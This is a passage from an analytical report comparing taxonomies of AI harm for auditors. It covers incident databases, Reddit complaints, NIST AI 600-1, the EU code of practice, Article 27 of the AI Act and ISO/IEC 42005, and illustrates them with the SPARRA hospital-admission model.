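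Other researchers have published figures, but for different tasks. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a taxonomy of AI security incidents, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) tested a taxonomy of responses to incidents, not harms.

| Source | What people labelled | Agreement between people | Agreement of a language model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm categories in 150 incidents | 0.73 (Krippendorff's alpha) | Not tested |
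| Jiao and colleagues | How the system failed in the same 150 | 0.67 (Krippendorff's alpha) | Not tested |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Five security incidents | 0.71 on average | About 0.55 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Responses in 300 records | 0.66 (share of labels in common) | Higher than between people |

These figures cannot be used to rank the taxonomies because they come from different measures. By convention, Krippendorff's alpha values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about failures as provisional. Their annotators disagreed most over improper and malicious use, and over whether a system had violated the norms of its setting or broken a governance rule. These judgments depend on intent or on which rules applied, which a short news report may not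 include. It is probably easier to establish what happened to the victim, which would explain the slightly better agreement on harms.

The two results for language models point in opposite directions. Models improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, but the tasks also differed, so the improvement may not fully explain the difference. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the level of agreement between people as the most a model can be expected to achieve. It tested one model in a single run, so it doesn't show whether that model would give the same answers again.

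Even if the annotators within each team agree perfectly, two teams' results may not be comparable. In one of Jiao's cases, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao's team allowed one individual harm per incident and chose loss of rights and freedoms, which they place under autonomy. In AIAAIC's taxonomy, the same harm would be loss of the right to liberty, under human rights, and an annotator could also record trauma. The two teams could therefore report different numbers of autonomy harms for the same incidents.

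### A taxonomy from complaints on Reddit

Incident databases mostly depend on somebody publishing a report. Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, looked for complaints that people had written themselves on the discussion website Reddit. They used a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, at every stage:

1. The model read 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and picked out 575,000 about harm from AI.
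2. It summarised each of these posts in two or three sentences.
3. It extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks" and "sycophancy and excessive agreement".
4. It merged similar concepts in batches of 200, until about 43,000 remained.
5. It arranged the 20,000 most common concepts into a taxonomy with two levels.
6. It assigned each post to one or more categories.

The computing cost about $3,500, so a company or regulator could afford to repeat the exercise regularly. The taxonomy has 12 categories and 47 subcategories, many of them familiar, such as financial scams, privacy violations and algorithmic bias. The most common category is user frustration, which applies to 45% of posts, followed by false or inaccurate output (16%) and psychological distress (14%). Rowe and colleagues accept that many of the posts expressing frustration are routine product complaints.

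The filter in the first step was deliberately loose. In a check of 100 posts, it caught 97% of those that described a harm, but only 70% of the posts it selected described one. If that rate held throughout, about 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts would not describe a harm. Two researchers checked the categories assigned to 60 posts. They agreed about 72% of the time and, after settling their differences, judged 89% of the labels correct.

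Rowe and colleagues then compared their taxonomy with the 24 subdomains in MIT's Repository. They judged that it fully covered 13 and partly covered eight, for example by including cyberattacks but not weapons. The three they judged uncovered were power centralisation, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. Reddit users sometimes wrote about the missing topics, but not often enough to produce a category. Such gaps are likely because only the most common concepts reach the method's fifth step, so even a serious harm can drop out if few people discuss it.

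The researchers conclude that their method reliably finds well-documented harms from people's interactions with AI. This seems a little generous, since their taxonomy fully covers just over half of MIT's subdomains, although several of the gaps concern society more than individual users. Some of the matches are also loose. They counted "unequal performance across groups" as covered by three subcategories, which concern demographic discrimination, hiring, and the pay and treatment of gig workers. These would be of little help to someone auditing SPARRA who wanted to compare the model's errors between age groups.

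Reddit users also described harms that MIT's taxonomy does not name. About 8,500 posts concerned grief at losing an AI companion. Such posts rose sharply within days of OpenAI launching GPT-5 and temporarily withdrawing the older GPT-4o in August 2025, and again when it retired GPT-4o permanently in February 2026. The Reddit-based taxonomy is also more detailed on privacy. MIT has one subdomain for compromised privacy, while Rowe and colleagues separate leaks of personal data, leaks of business secrets, training on people's data without consent, and surveillance, each of which needs a different test in an audit.

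Rowe and colleagues note that people who post on Reddit are more likely than the general public to be young, male, American and highly educated, and that over 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing. The researchers also chose the forums with the highest share of complaints about AI. Older patients, who are important to SPARRA, are probably rare in this sample. People can also complain about an AI system only if they know or suspect that one is involved.

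### Developers, researchers and incident reports compared

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of source by sorting their contents into MIT's seven domains. It covered 37,401 mentions of risk by developers, the 967 entries then in MIT's Repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The table combines discrimination with AI safety and failures in one row, and the researchers' figure for that row is what remains after the other domains are subtracted.

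| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI safety and failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers focused on technical issues and seldom mentioned what other people might do with a model, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers also overlook malicious use, but the evidence for that is weaker, since 17% is not far below 22%. The gap is proportionally larger for misinformation, where the researchers' share is less than half the share of incidents.

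Researchers gave far more space to socioeconomic and environmental harms than these harms occupy in the incident record. Rao and colleagues consider this forward-looking because such harms take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news. That is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it, since the same gap would appear if researchers had overestimated these harms.

The figures for developers need some caution. Only 14% of their model cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information. Many of the rest were copies. Rao and colleagues included the copies in this comparison, reasoning that the other two sources also contain repetition. But a developer who adapts an existing model and leaves its card unchanged may not have thought about the risks.

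A language model did much of the sorting, which introduced some error. When Rao and colleagues tested it on entries that people had already coded for MIT's Repository, it chose the same domain 83% of the time. Its choices differed from theirs most often when it chose malicious use, misinformation or AI safety. Many of these differences were matters of judgement, such as how to classify an entry about AI-generated content that spreads both falsehoods and discrimination. A gap of a few percentage points, like the one between developers and incidents on misinformation, could therefore come from the labelling.

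The AI Incident Database publishes its own automatic labels for the same seven domains. Malicious use has the most incidents (283), followed by AI safety and failures (261) and discrimination and toxicity (219). Rao and colleagues ranked these three in the opposite order. The mix of reported incidents may have changed as the database grew, or the two classifiers may separate the domains differently.

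### What each source sees and misses

These sources differ mainly in who has to notice the harm. Incident databases depend on events that outsiders can see and report, so they cover fraud, wrongful arrests and physical accidents well but gradual harms poorly. Complaints depend on users connecting a bad experience with AI. They are good for finding new and everyday problems, including emotional ones that an outsider might dismiss, but they overrepresent people who post. Developers' notes are the most specific about a model's technical limits but contain little about its use. Researchers can describe harms that nobody has suffered yet or that are spread thinly across society, but nobody may have checked whether these harms happen.

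An auditor can fill some of these gaps by consulting several sources. For a public chatbot, recent complaints and incidents of misuse would add a good deal to a taxonomy based on the literature. They would probably add less for SPARRA, because patients may never learn their scores and a missed chance of preventive care is unlikely to make the news. GPs and hospital staff are more likely to notice when patients with low scores keep arriving as emergencies, but an auditor would have to ask them about it.

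## Lists of harms in laws and standards

An auditor working from research papers or incident reports can leave out any harm that seems irrelevant. Laws, official guidance and technical standards can limit that choice, because a regulator or client may expect an audit to cover certain categories. Some of these documents set the categories in advance, while others require an organisation to identify the harms of its own system, which is close to asking for a local harm list. Their legal force also varies, and is weakest for the document with the longest list.

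### 314 risks from government and company rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* examines which risks governments and AI companies name in their own rules. Researchers from Stanford, Virginia Tech and several other institutions collected eight government policies from the EU, the United States and mainland China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They chose government policies that placed at least some binding restrictions on generative AI. The company documents were acceptable use policies, which list what people may not do with a model.

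The researchers read every line of each document and recorded the risks it explicitly named, rewording them where two policies described the same thing differently. For example, OpenAI banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, and Google banned the unlicensed practice of any profession with its Gemma models. The researchers recorded legal, medical and financial advice as shared risks, and added accounting and government services as separate risks because only Google's policy named them. They did this by hand because a language model might have invented entries.

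The taxonomy groups 314 specific risks into 45 categories, then into 16, and finally into four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. The total partly reflects how the policies were written. A policy that bans unqualified advice in five named professions can produce five risks, whereas a general ban produces one.

Four developers (DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI) each covered more than 70% of the 45 categories. The researchers warn that coverage does not measure how much a company does about safety. DeepSeek covered the most, but it was also the only developer offering services in all three jurisdictions. Some risks in company policies, such as "subverting state power", come from Chinese rules that the researchers regard as censorship. An auditor who treated all 314 entries as harms could mark a model down for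 allowing political criticism.

Inclusion in AIR 2024 does not make a category compulsory. An acceptable use policy binds a company's customers, and a law applies only within its jurisdiction, so an auditor has to trace each category back to its source to learn whether anyone must cover it. The sources also change. AIR 2024 came out before the EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and President Trump has since revoked the US executive order it drew on. The taxonomy is also of limited use for SPARRA, which only produces a hospital-admission score, so categories such as writing malware don't apply to it.

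### NIST's twelve risk areas

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a much shorter list for generative AI. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, wrote it under the same executive order, as a companion to the general framework that NIST had published in January 2023. NIST released a draft in April 2024 and replaced it with the final version, AI 600-1, that July, as Werner (2024), in *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*, explains. The summary in *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* gives the twelve areas:

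| Risk area | Typical concern |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information | Help with making weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements presented as fact |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement or threats |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Energy used to train and run models |
| Harmful bias | Worse results for some groups |
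| Human-AI configuration | People relying too heavily on a system |
| Information integrity | Disinformation on a large scale |
| Information security | Help with hacking, or attacks on the model |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work |
| Obscene or degrading content | Sexual images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Faults in parts bought from other suppliers |

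The list mixes harms with their causes. A faulty component from a supplier could lead to a privacy leak, a biased result or a security failure, so an auditor cannot measure "value chain" as a separate harm. The areas also fit generative systems much better than predictive ones. Bias, privacy and overreliance all matter for SPARRA, but if the model scored a patient too low for reasons unrelated to group membership, the missed preventive care would not clearly fit any of the areas.

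AI 600-1 is voluntary, and its future is uncertain. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the document in June 2026 but said the agency was revising the main framework. In July 2025 the White House had told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for risk managers, the framework's measure on evaluating bias was still in place in March 2026. If NIST makes similar cuts to AI 600-1, the areas most at risk are information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. Auditors who use the list would therefore benefit from recording its version and keeping any harm that still matters to the people affected, even if NIST drops it.

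### Four fixed risks and an open procedure

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines a fixed list of risks with a procedure for adding to it. The code is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), concerns "systemic" risks, which are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread widely. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these obligations.

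Every company that signs the chapter has to assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- Harmful manipulation: a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

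The company must also look for other systemic risks. The full identification process works as follows:

1. The company lists risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. It starts from five broad types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on the code's examples, such as risks to privacy, the environment and public mental health. It also takes account of general evidence, such as research and incident databases, what it knows about its own and similar models, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office.
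2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. For instance, it considers how quickly the damage could occur and whether anyone could reverse it. Possible sources include the model's abilities, its tendencies (such as discriminatory bias) and the way people use it.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.
4. It adds the four fixed risks, whatever it decided in step 3.
5. It develops scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

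The company then estimates each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete at least one full assessment before putting the model on the market.

This design keeps the four fixed risks on every developer's list, but its filter for other risks is narrow. If a developer finds that its chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in a particular dialect, the problem belongs on the list in step 1, because non-discrimination is one of the code's examples. In step 3, however, the developer could drop the problem, even though it would still affect patients, on the grounds that much weaker models have the same fault and the risk is therefore not specific to advanced capabilities.

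The filter makes sense in rules for a few very powerful models, since other laws deal with discrimination. An auditing tool could use the same structure but would need a different filter, perhaps one based on how badly a harm affects people. Its designers would also need to decide who applies the filter. Under the code, the company applies it. The introductory recitals recognise the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society", but do not give them a say in which risks stay on the list.

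### What Article 27 and ISO/IEC 42005 ask about people affected

The code applies to models, whereas Article 27 of the AI Act applies to systems in use. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. High-risk systems are those used for purposes listed in the Act, but Article 27 exempts systems used in critical infrastructure.

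The European Commission's *Article 27* page has no list of harms. An organisation must describe how, when and how often it will use the AI system, then identify the kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect in that setting. It must then set out the specific risks of harm to those people, taking account of information from the provider. Finally, it must describe its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

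If a health authority in an EU country used a model like SPARRA and the model counted as high-risk, naming "patients" as the affected group would probably be too broad. The authority might need to name people with few medical records as a group, and missed preventive care as a risk to them. The result would come close to a local harm list, except that the organisation using the system can write it alone. Recital 96, which explains the article, suggests that organisations could involve representatives of the affected groups where appropriate, but it does not create a duty to do so.

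Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by that date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Many public systems already in use could therefore go without an assessment for several more years.

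The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers similar topics for organisations in any country. It has separate clauses on people directly affected by a system and on other interested parties, and further clauses on benefits and harms, system failures, and foreseeable misuse. An annex contains a taxonomy of harms and benefits, but it takes up no more than two pages and is informative, meaning that organisations do not have to follow it. Another annex has a template for the assessment.

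Like Article 27, the assessment covers the people affected before the harms. This order is useful because it prompts an auditor to ask what each group could lose. An auditor using a list like NIST's could work through all twelve areas without identifying the patients whom a system serves badly.

*Impact Matters!* notes that the standard lists topics for an assessment but no concrete questions, so someone still has to decide what to ask a patient or a GP. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the 39-page document, which may put off community groups.

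*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that an organisation cannot be certified for following ISO/IEC 42005, though it can for ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard on managing AI across an organisation. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) adds that ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment for systems with a high potential impact on individuals, groups or society. A customer who insists on ISO/IEC 42001 certification can therefore make an assessment of such systems compulsory in practice, even where no law requires one.

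### Risks that governance documents rarely cover

Laws and standards also leave out some kinds of harm more often than others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to compare about 1,000 governance documents from CSET's AGORA archive with the 24 subdomains of MIT's Repository.

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
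| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Compromise of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Two of the topics that are rare in laws, AI welfare and multi-agent risks, are also rare in the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues collected, so lawmakers are not unusual in passing over them. Power centralisation and environmental harm are also rare in laws, but they appear in 41% and 38% of those frameworks. For these topics, what governments have tried to regulate seems to differ from what people who write about AI worry about. The MIT team suggests that some risks fit existing legal concepts better than others. Privacy law was well established before generative AI, whereas few legal tools exist for the declining value of human work.

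Most of the documents are proposals from the US government, many of which may never become law, so the ranking shows what American officials and legislators have considered more than what auditors must cover. The model also tended to overrate documents that used governance language, which may help explain why governance failure ranks so high when only 27% of the frameworks include it. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, in which researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, a small test for such a varied archive.

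### Legal force and minimal compliance

Supporters of legal lists can point out that many voluntary audits lead to no accountability. Under Article 27, an organisation must send its completed assessment to a public authority and update it when circumstances change. A patients' group that draws up its own list has no comparable way to make anyone respond. CSET similarly argues that the code of practice could meaningfully improve AI safety if companies adopt it widely.

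Shared categories can also reduce the work of proving compliance. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match leaks of personal data to seven outside frameworks, including NIST's list and the AI Act, so one test can provide evidence for all seven. Researchers also build tests around official categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a benchmark based on AIR 2024's categories, and the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes other benchmarks emerging for the risks in the EU code.

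The opposing worry is that organisations will do only what the text requires. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the article's limited scope, minimal procedural safeguards and lack of any binding requirement for public participation. Article 27 also lets an organisation rely, in similar cases, on an earlier assessment or on one by the system's provider. Since the 2026 amendments, the organisation can also refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them. These shortcuts reduce duplicated work, but they also make it easier to reuse a general list of harms that nobody has checked against local conditions.

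Vague legal terms also allow minimal compliance. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires "accuracy" but gives little guidance on how to break it down into things an auditor can measure. An organisation could choose a measure on which its system does well. For example, an audit of SPARRA that measured only calibration would probably produce a good result without examining who had missed out on care.

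How far each argument applies depends on the document:

| Document | Harms fixed in advance | Harms to identify case by case | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 | 314 specific risks | None | No force of its own |
| NIST AI 600-1 | 12 areas | Through the main framework, which asks users to establish the context | Voluntary |
| EU code, safety chapter | 4 systemic risks | Other systemic risks from the model | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
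| Article 27 | None | Specific risks to the groups affected | Binding from December 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Optional taxonomy in an annex | Benefits and harms of the system | Voluntary |

The detailed lists have little legal force of their own, and Article 27, the one provision that will directly bind organisations, has no list. The common objection to legal checklists, that people will tick the boxes and stop, therefore applies more to NIST's areas or the code's four risks than to Article 27. The danger with Article 27 is that an organisation will describe the affected groups and the risks so broadly that its answers would suit almost any system.

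Nobody can yet tell how common this will be, because no organisation has had to complete an assessment under the article. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights are already trying to prevent it with *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which divides the assessment into five phases and is mainly for public authorities. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes the guide's aim as meaningful practice rather than a formal exercise. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum standard, so national authorities may be able to demand more.

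The law seems more likely to ensure that organisations carry out an assessment than that they do it well. Even so, Article 27 gives auditors a strong argument for local work, because it requires specific risks to particular groups in a specific context. A list copied from a general taxonomy would be unlikely to meet that requirement, whereas one drawn up with those groups would be direct evidence of the risks they face in that context. Whether organisations accept this argument will depend on how closely the authorities read the results, because Article 27 requires organisations to submit them but not to wait for approval.

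## Judging whether a taxonomy fits a system, and adapting it

An auditor is unlikely to find a ready-made taxonomy that fits a system exactly, and will usually have to adapt the closest one. Six questions can guide the choice, and the auditor can answer most of them by taking a few harms that the system's users already worry about and trying to place each in the taxonomy.

### Six questions to ask of a taxonomy

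| Question | How to check | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover this type of system and sector? | Compare the system's outputs with the taxonomy's examples | Choose another taxonomy |
| Does it name the people affected? | Look for them in the definitions | Add them to each category |
| Is each category narrow enough to test? | Try to describe a single test for it | Split the category |
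| Does it keep harms apart from mechanisms and causes? | Ask what a person would lose in each case | Record mechanisms and causes separately |
| Can lay participants apply its words? | Have two of them sort the same harms separately | Reword the categories and add examples |
| Does somebody maintain it? | Look for dated versions and a record of changes | Save a copy and note the version |

The type of system matters most, because other weaknesses are easier to fix. An auditor can reword a category or split it in two, but would have to rewrite much of a chatbot taxonomy to use it for a model that produces a single number. Auditors of predictive models also have fewer taxonomies to choose from. Of the 74 frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed, 13 concerned large language models and ten concerned generative AI, but only three specified machine learning. Another 27 did not define the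 type of AI.

Some taxonomies fit one type of system closely. In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), members of the public audited ranked search results. For the search "famous doctor", one ranking model did well on standard technical measures, but the audit showed that its results favoured biographies of European men. The researchers developed a taxonomy of search harms from what users noticed. This taxonomy would probably suit another search engine but be of little use for SPARRA.

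Auditors can easily overlook the people a system affects when only professionals use it. MIT's definition of overreliance concerns "users" who trust an AI system too much. SPARRA's users are GPs, but if a GP relied too heavily on a low score, the patient would suffer the harm. An auditor who kept MIT's wording might interview only the GPs.

Lay participants may struggle with terms such as "loss of consensus reality", and even a short classification may need explanation. The groups in *Queering the Audits* saw an introductory presentation on the 4Cs before sorting harms.

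Updating a taxonomy keeps it current but can make old audits harder to interpret. In the journal version of MIT's taxonomy, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud and scams. On the MIT AI Risk Repository's website, the two numbers are swapped. If an auditor records only "4.2", a later reader may not know whether the harm involved a scam or a weapon, so it is safer to record the category's name and definition, and the taxonomy's version.

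### Translating a taxonomy for a sector

In *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) argue that general taxonomies are too broad to use in a particular sector without reworking. The norms of a setting partly determine what counts as a harm and how serious it is. Schools, for example, have norms that differ from those of wider society and sometimes conflict with them, so a category written for society as a whole can miss or underrate a harm in a school.

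They distinguish translation, in which specialists find equivalent terms, from "vernacularization", in which a community adopts an outside idea and reshapes it to fit its own values. The second term comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who used it to describe how communities adopt human rights.

Their example is misinformation in education. They identify four features of education that matter here:

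- Learners need a safe space for mistakes, though they accept more supervision than adults usually would.
- Teachers have an authority that depends on people seeing it as legitimate.
- People learn partly by watching and working with others.
- The aim is to change learners and society, not just to pass on what exists.

With these features in mind, Kennedy and Vargas Campos turn "Misinformation Harms" into "Accuracy, Authenticity and Treatment Harms". The new category covers material that looks correct but is false or depends on reasoning experts have rejected. The consequences of such material include weaker relationships between learners and teachers, less trust in teaching, and lost chances for learners to develop.

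They then apply Weidinger's three layers. At the capability layer, a student may do badly because an AI system taught them something false or marked their answers wrongly. At the human interaction layer, the student may fail a class or fall out with a teacher. At the systemic layer, students may leave education poorly prepared for work. Teachers may also be blamed for the system's errors, and someone working from a general definition of misinformation would be unlikely to think of them as victims.

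This is a good argument for reworking the categories, but it doesn't show that the method works. Kennedy and Vargas Campos say that communities must drive the process, yet they produced the example themselves by applying ideas from education research, and they call it "one plausible result". Some of the new entries are also harder to test than the original. An auditor can measure how often a system marks correct answers wrong, but it is much less clear how to measure a reduced capacity to contribute to social transformation.

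For *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), health care researchers similarly asked nine outside specialists from the US, in fields such as social justice, medicine and law, what a general taxonomy of equity harms might miss when language models answer medical questions. The researchers then added questions to their assessment about whether an answer contained any bias and about specific kinds of bias, such as stereotyping. The consultation clearly changed the assessment, but the added questions would suit many other sectors too, and the researchers consulted experts rather than patients.

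Kennedy and Vargas Campos acknowledge that their approach takes time and money and depends on access to the community. People whom earlier researchers treated badly may refuse to take part. Kennedy and Vargas Campos are less concerned about comparability, and argue that a mismatch between general and local categories is a problem only if people treat the general ones as doctrine.

That may be true for a school, but a regulator would still have trouble comparing two audits if one auditor counted misinformation and the other counted "accuracy, authenticity and treatment" harms. The second total could include marking errors that the first left out. Keeping the original category beside the new one, as Kennedy and Vargas Campos do in their example, would reduce the difficulty but not remove it, because the two categories cover different things.

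### The design rules of the Eticas taxonomy

The auditing firm Eticas built its taxonomy around what auditors can test. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say it grew out of work on more than 50 AI systems in 12 sectors, including models that predict when a patient's condition will deteriorate. Version 3.0.0, from July 2026, has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories.

Each subcategory should need one test protocol, and this rule determines how many subcategories there are. Eticas splits a risk if auditors would need two different methods to assess it, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. The sub-groups also reflect differences in method. Under bias and fairness, auditors use statistics to examine unequal outcomes, content analysis to examine demeaning portrayals, and long-term monitoring to examine bias that develops over time.

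The rule is useful but less precise than it sounds. For example, the subcategory on unequal outcomes for protected groups includes both worse performance for some groups and designs that exclude disabled people. An auditor would probably compare error rates across groups to check for the first and watch disabled people use the system to check for the second. It is a matter of judgement whether these count as one protocol or two.

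Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that a comprehensive audit typically covers ten to thirty subcategories. This seems a manageable number for a team, but they publish no figures from individual audits to support it. They also say that such audits cover five to twelve categories, although their taxonomy has only ten. The range is best treated as a rule of thumb.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues disclose the firm's commercial interest. This matters because they mainly criticize other taxonomies for not showing how to carry out a test, and most of the firm's own tests are private. Outsiders can read only 32 of the 70 subcategories and eight of the ten categories. One of the two unpublished categories covers overreliance and the loss of meaningful human control, both of which an auditor of SPARRA would want to examine. Anyone can still apply the rule about test protocols without buying anything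 from the firm.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also object that MIT's Repository mixes harms with mechanisms and causes. Slattery and colleagues could reply that a review has to preserve its sources, and that rewriting the entries to fit one scheme would have hidden how the original frameworks differed. Galdon Clavell and colleagues largely concede this, calling the problem "the cost of comprehensiveness".

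The objection applies most strongly to the database of 1,725 entries, which few auditors would use as a checklist. MIT's 24 subdomains are much easier to manage, but some of them are causes, which an auditor still has to separate from the harms.

Some taxonomies are also out of date, particularly for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps with little human involvement. Eticas compared its category for agents with 18 other frameworks. It found only weak matches in the EU's AI Act and NIST's main framework, and none in ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST AI 600-1. Most of the close matches were in frameworks from 2025 or later, such as a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain that laws and standards take years to agree, whereas agents came into use over about 18 months.

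The comparison depends on how Eticas's staff read each framework, and some of their results are odd. They record a close match with AIR 2024, although they say every framework with direct coverage dates from 2025 or later. They also record no match with MIT's taxonomy, although it has a subdomain for multi-agent risks. Still, anyone auditing an agent would be wise to check a taxonomy's date and add a recent list if the taxonomy predates 2025.

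### Two adaptations

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents a framework that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, designed for others to customise. The framework is based on experience of annotating about 100 incidents. Its fixed core has four elements, all of which must be present for an AI harm to exist: an entity, a harm or potential harm that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The entity can be a person, a place or a thing. The link is direct if the harm would not have happened had the system behaved differently.

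The framework also separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones, such as psychological harm. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might see only an inconvenience, while others might think the referee or the fans suffered distress.

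Organisations can change most of the rest, in six steps:

1. Study the available incident data and decide what the analysis is for.
2. Define the key terms, including "AI", and the categories of harm.
3. Add, combine or remove categories.
4. Document the definitions and changes, with examples of borderline cases.
5. Try the new version on a representative set of incidents and refine it.
6. Repeat the process.

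Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a vehicle depot that uses AI to decide which repairs are most urgent. The depot could add lost time as a tangible harm, since delays that cost no money might still leave too few vehicles ready for use.

An organisation that tailors a list to its interests and data can lose relevant harms and distinctions, as CSET's own customisation for the AI Incident Database shows. CSET recorded only three types of intangible harm: detrimental content, unequal treatment, and damage to rights or democratic norms. It left out privacy violations and psychological harm, though Hoffmann and Frase recognised that both were relevant. It also stopped separating actual from potential intangible harms, because news reports rarely gave enough detail.

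An auditor of SPARRA would find parts of the framework difficult to use. There is no ready collection of SPARRA incidents to study in step 1. The direct link is also hard to establish, because nobody can easily show that a patient would have avoided hospital if the score had been higher. The requirement to document changes is more helpful, because it lets readers trace each customised category back to the common core and see where two lists still agree. An organisation can therefore adapt the framework without giving up all comparability.

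C2PA is a coalition that develops a technical standard for recording where digital media come from and how people have edited them. Its harms taskforce reviewed several methods and chose to adapt an existing taxonomy, Microsoft's Harms Modelling Framework, along with a human rights assessment from the organisation BSR.

The taskforce changed Microsoft's harm categories to treat established concerns about human rights, privacy and security as parts of wider harms, such as inequality and discrimination. It also wanted the categories to reflect the people the standard would affect, including media organisations, citizen journalists and human rights defenders. A human rights defender, for instance, might need to prove that a video is genuine without revealing who filmed it. The taskforce also consulted outside groups, particularly communities that designers often exclude.

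C2PA deliberately kept some categories broader than others and accepted that they overlapped. This probably helped the taskforce think of more harms, but it would make the categories harder to test one at a time. The taskforce also described three scenarios (initial adoption, wide adoption and ongoing maintenance), and its first assessment covered only initial adoption. Using separate scenarios would suit SPARRA too, since some harms may appear only when GPs across the country change to a new version.

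### Screening MIT's subdomains for SPARRA

The screening below is the author's own illustration, not the result of an audit. It sorts the 24 subdomains by whether SPARRA could plausibly cause each harm through its scores, its data or the way people use it. Those people include GPs and planners. The Vallejos Group notes that planners can use the scores in aggregate to estimate demand and allocate resources.

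| Domain | Keep | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | **Unfair discrimination:** some groups could receive less preventive care. **Unequal performance:** the score could miss more emergencies in some groups. | **Toxic content:** SPARRA produces only a number. |
| Privacy and security | **Privacy:** the model uses health records, and a score reveals something about a person's health. **Security:** an intruder could read or alter the data. | None |
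| Misinformation | None | **False information:** wrong scores fit better under lack of capability. **Pollution of the information ecosystem:** SPARRA does not produce content for the public. |
| Malicious actors and misuse | None | **All three subdomains:** SPARRA produces no text, images or code to misuse. Misuse of the scores themselves fits under privacy. |
| Human-computer interaction | **Overreliance:** a GP could trust a low score despite worrying symptoms. **Loss of agency:** patients may have no say in how a score affects their care. | None |
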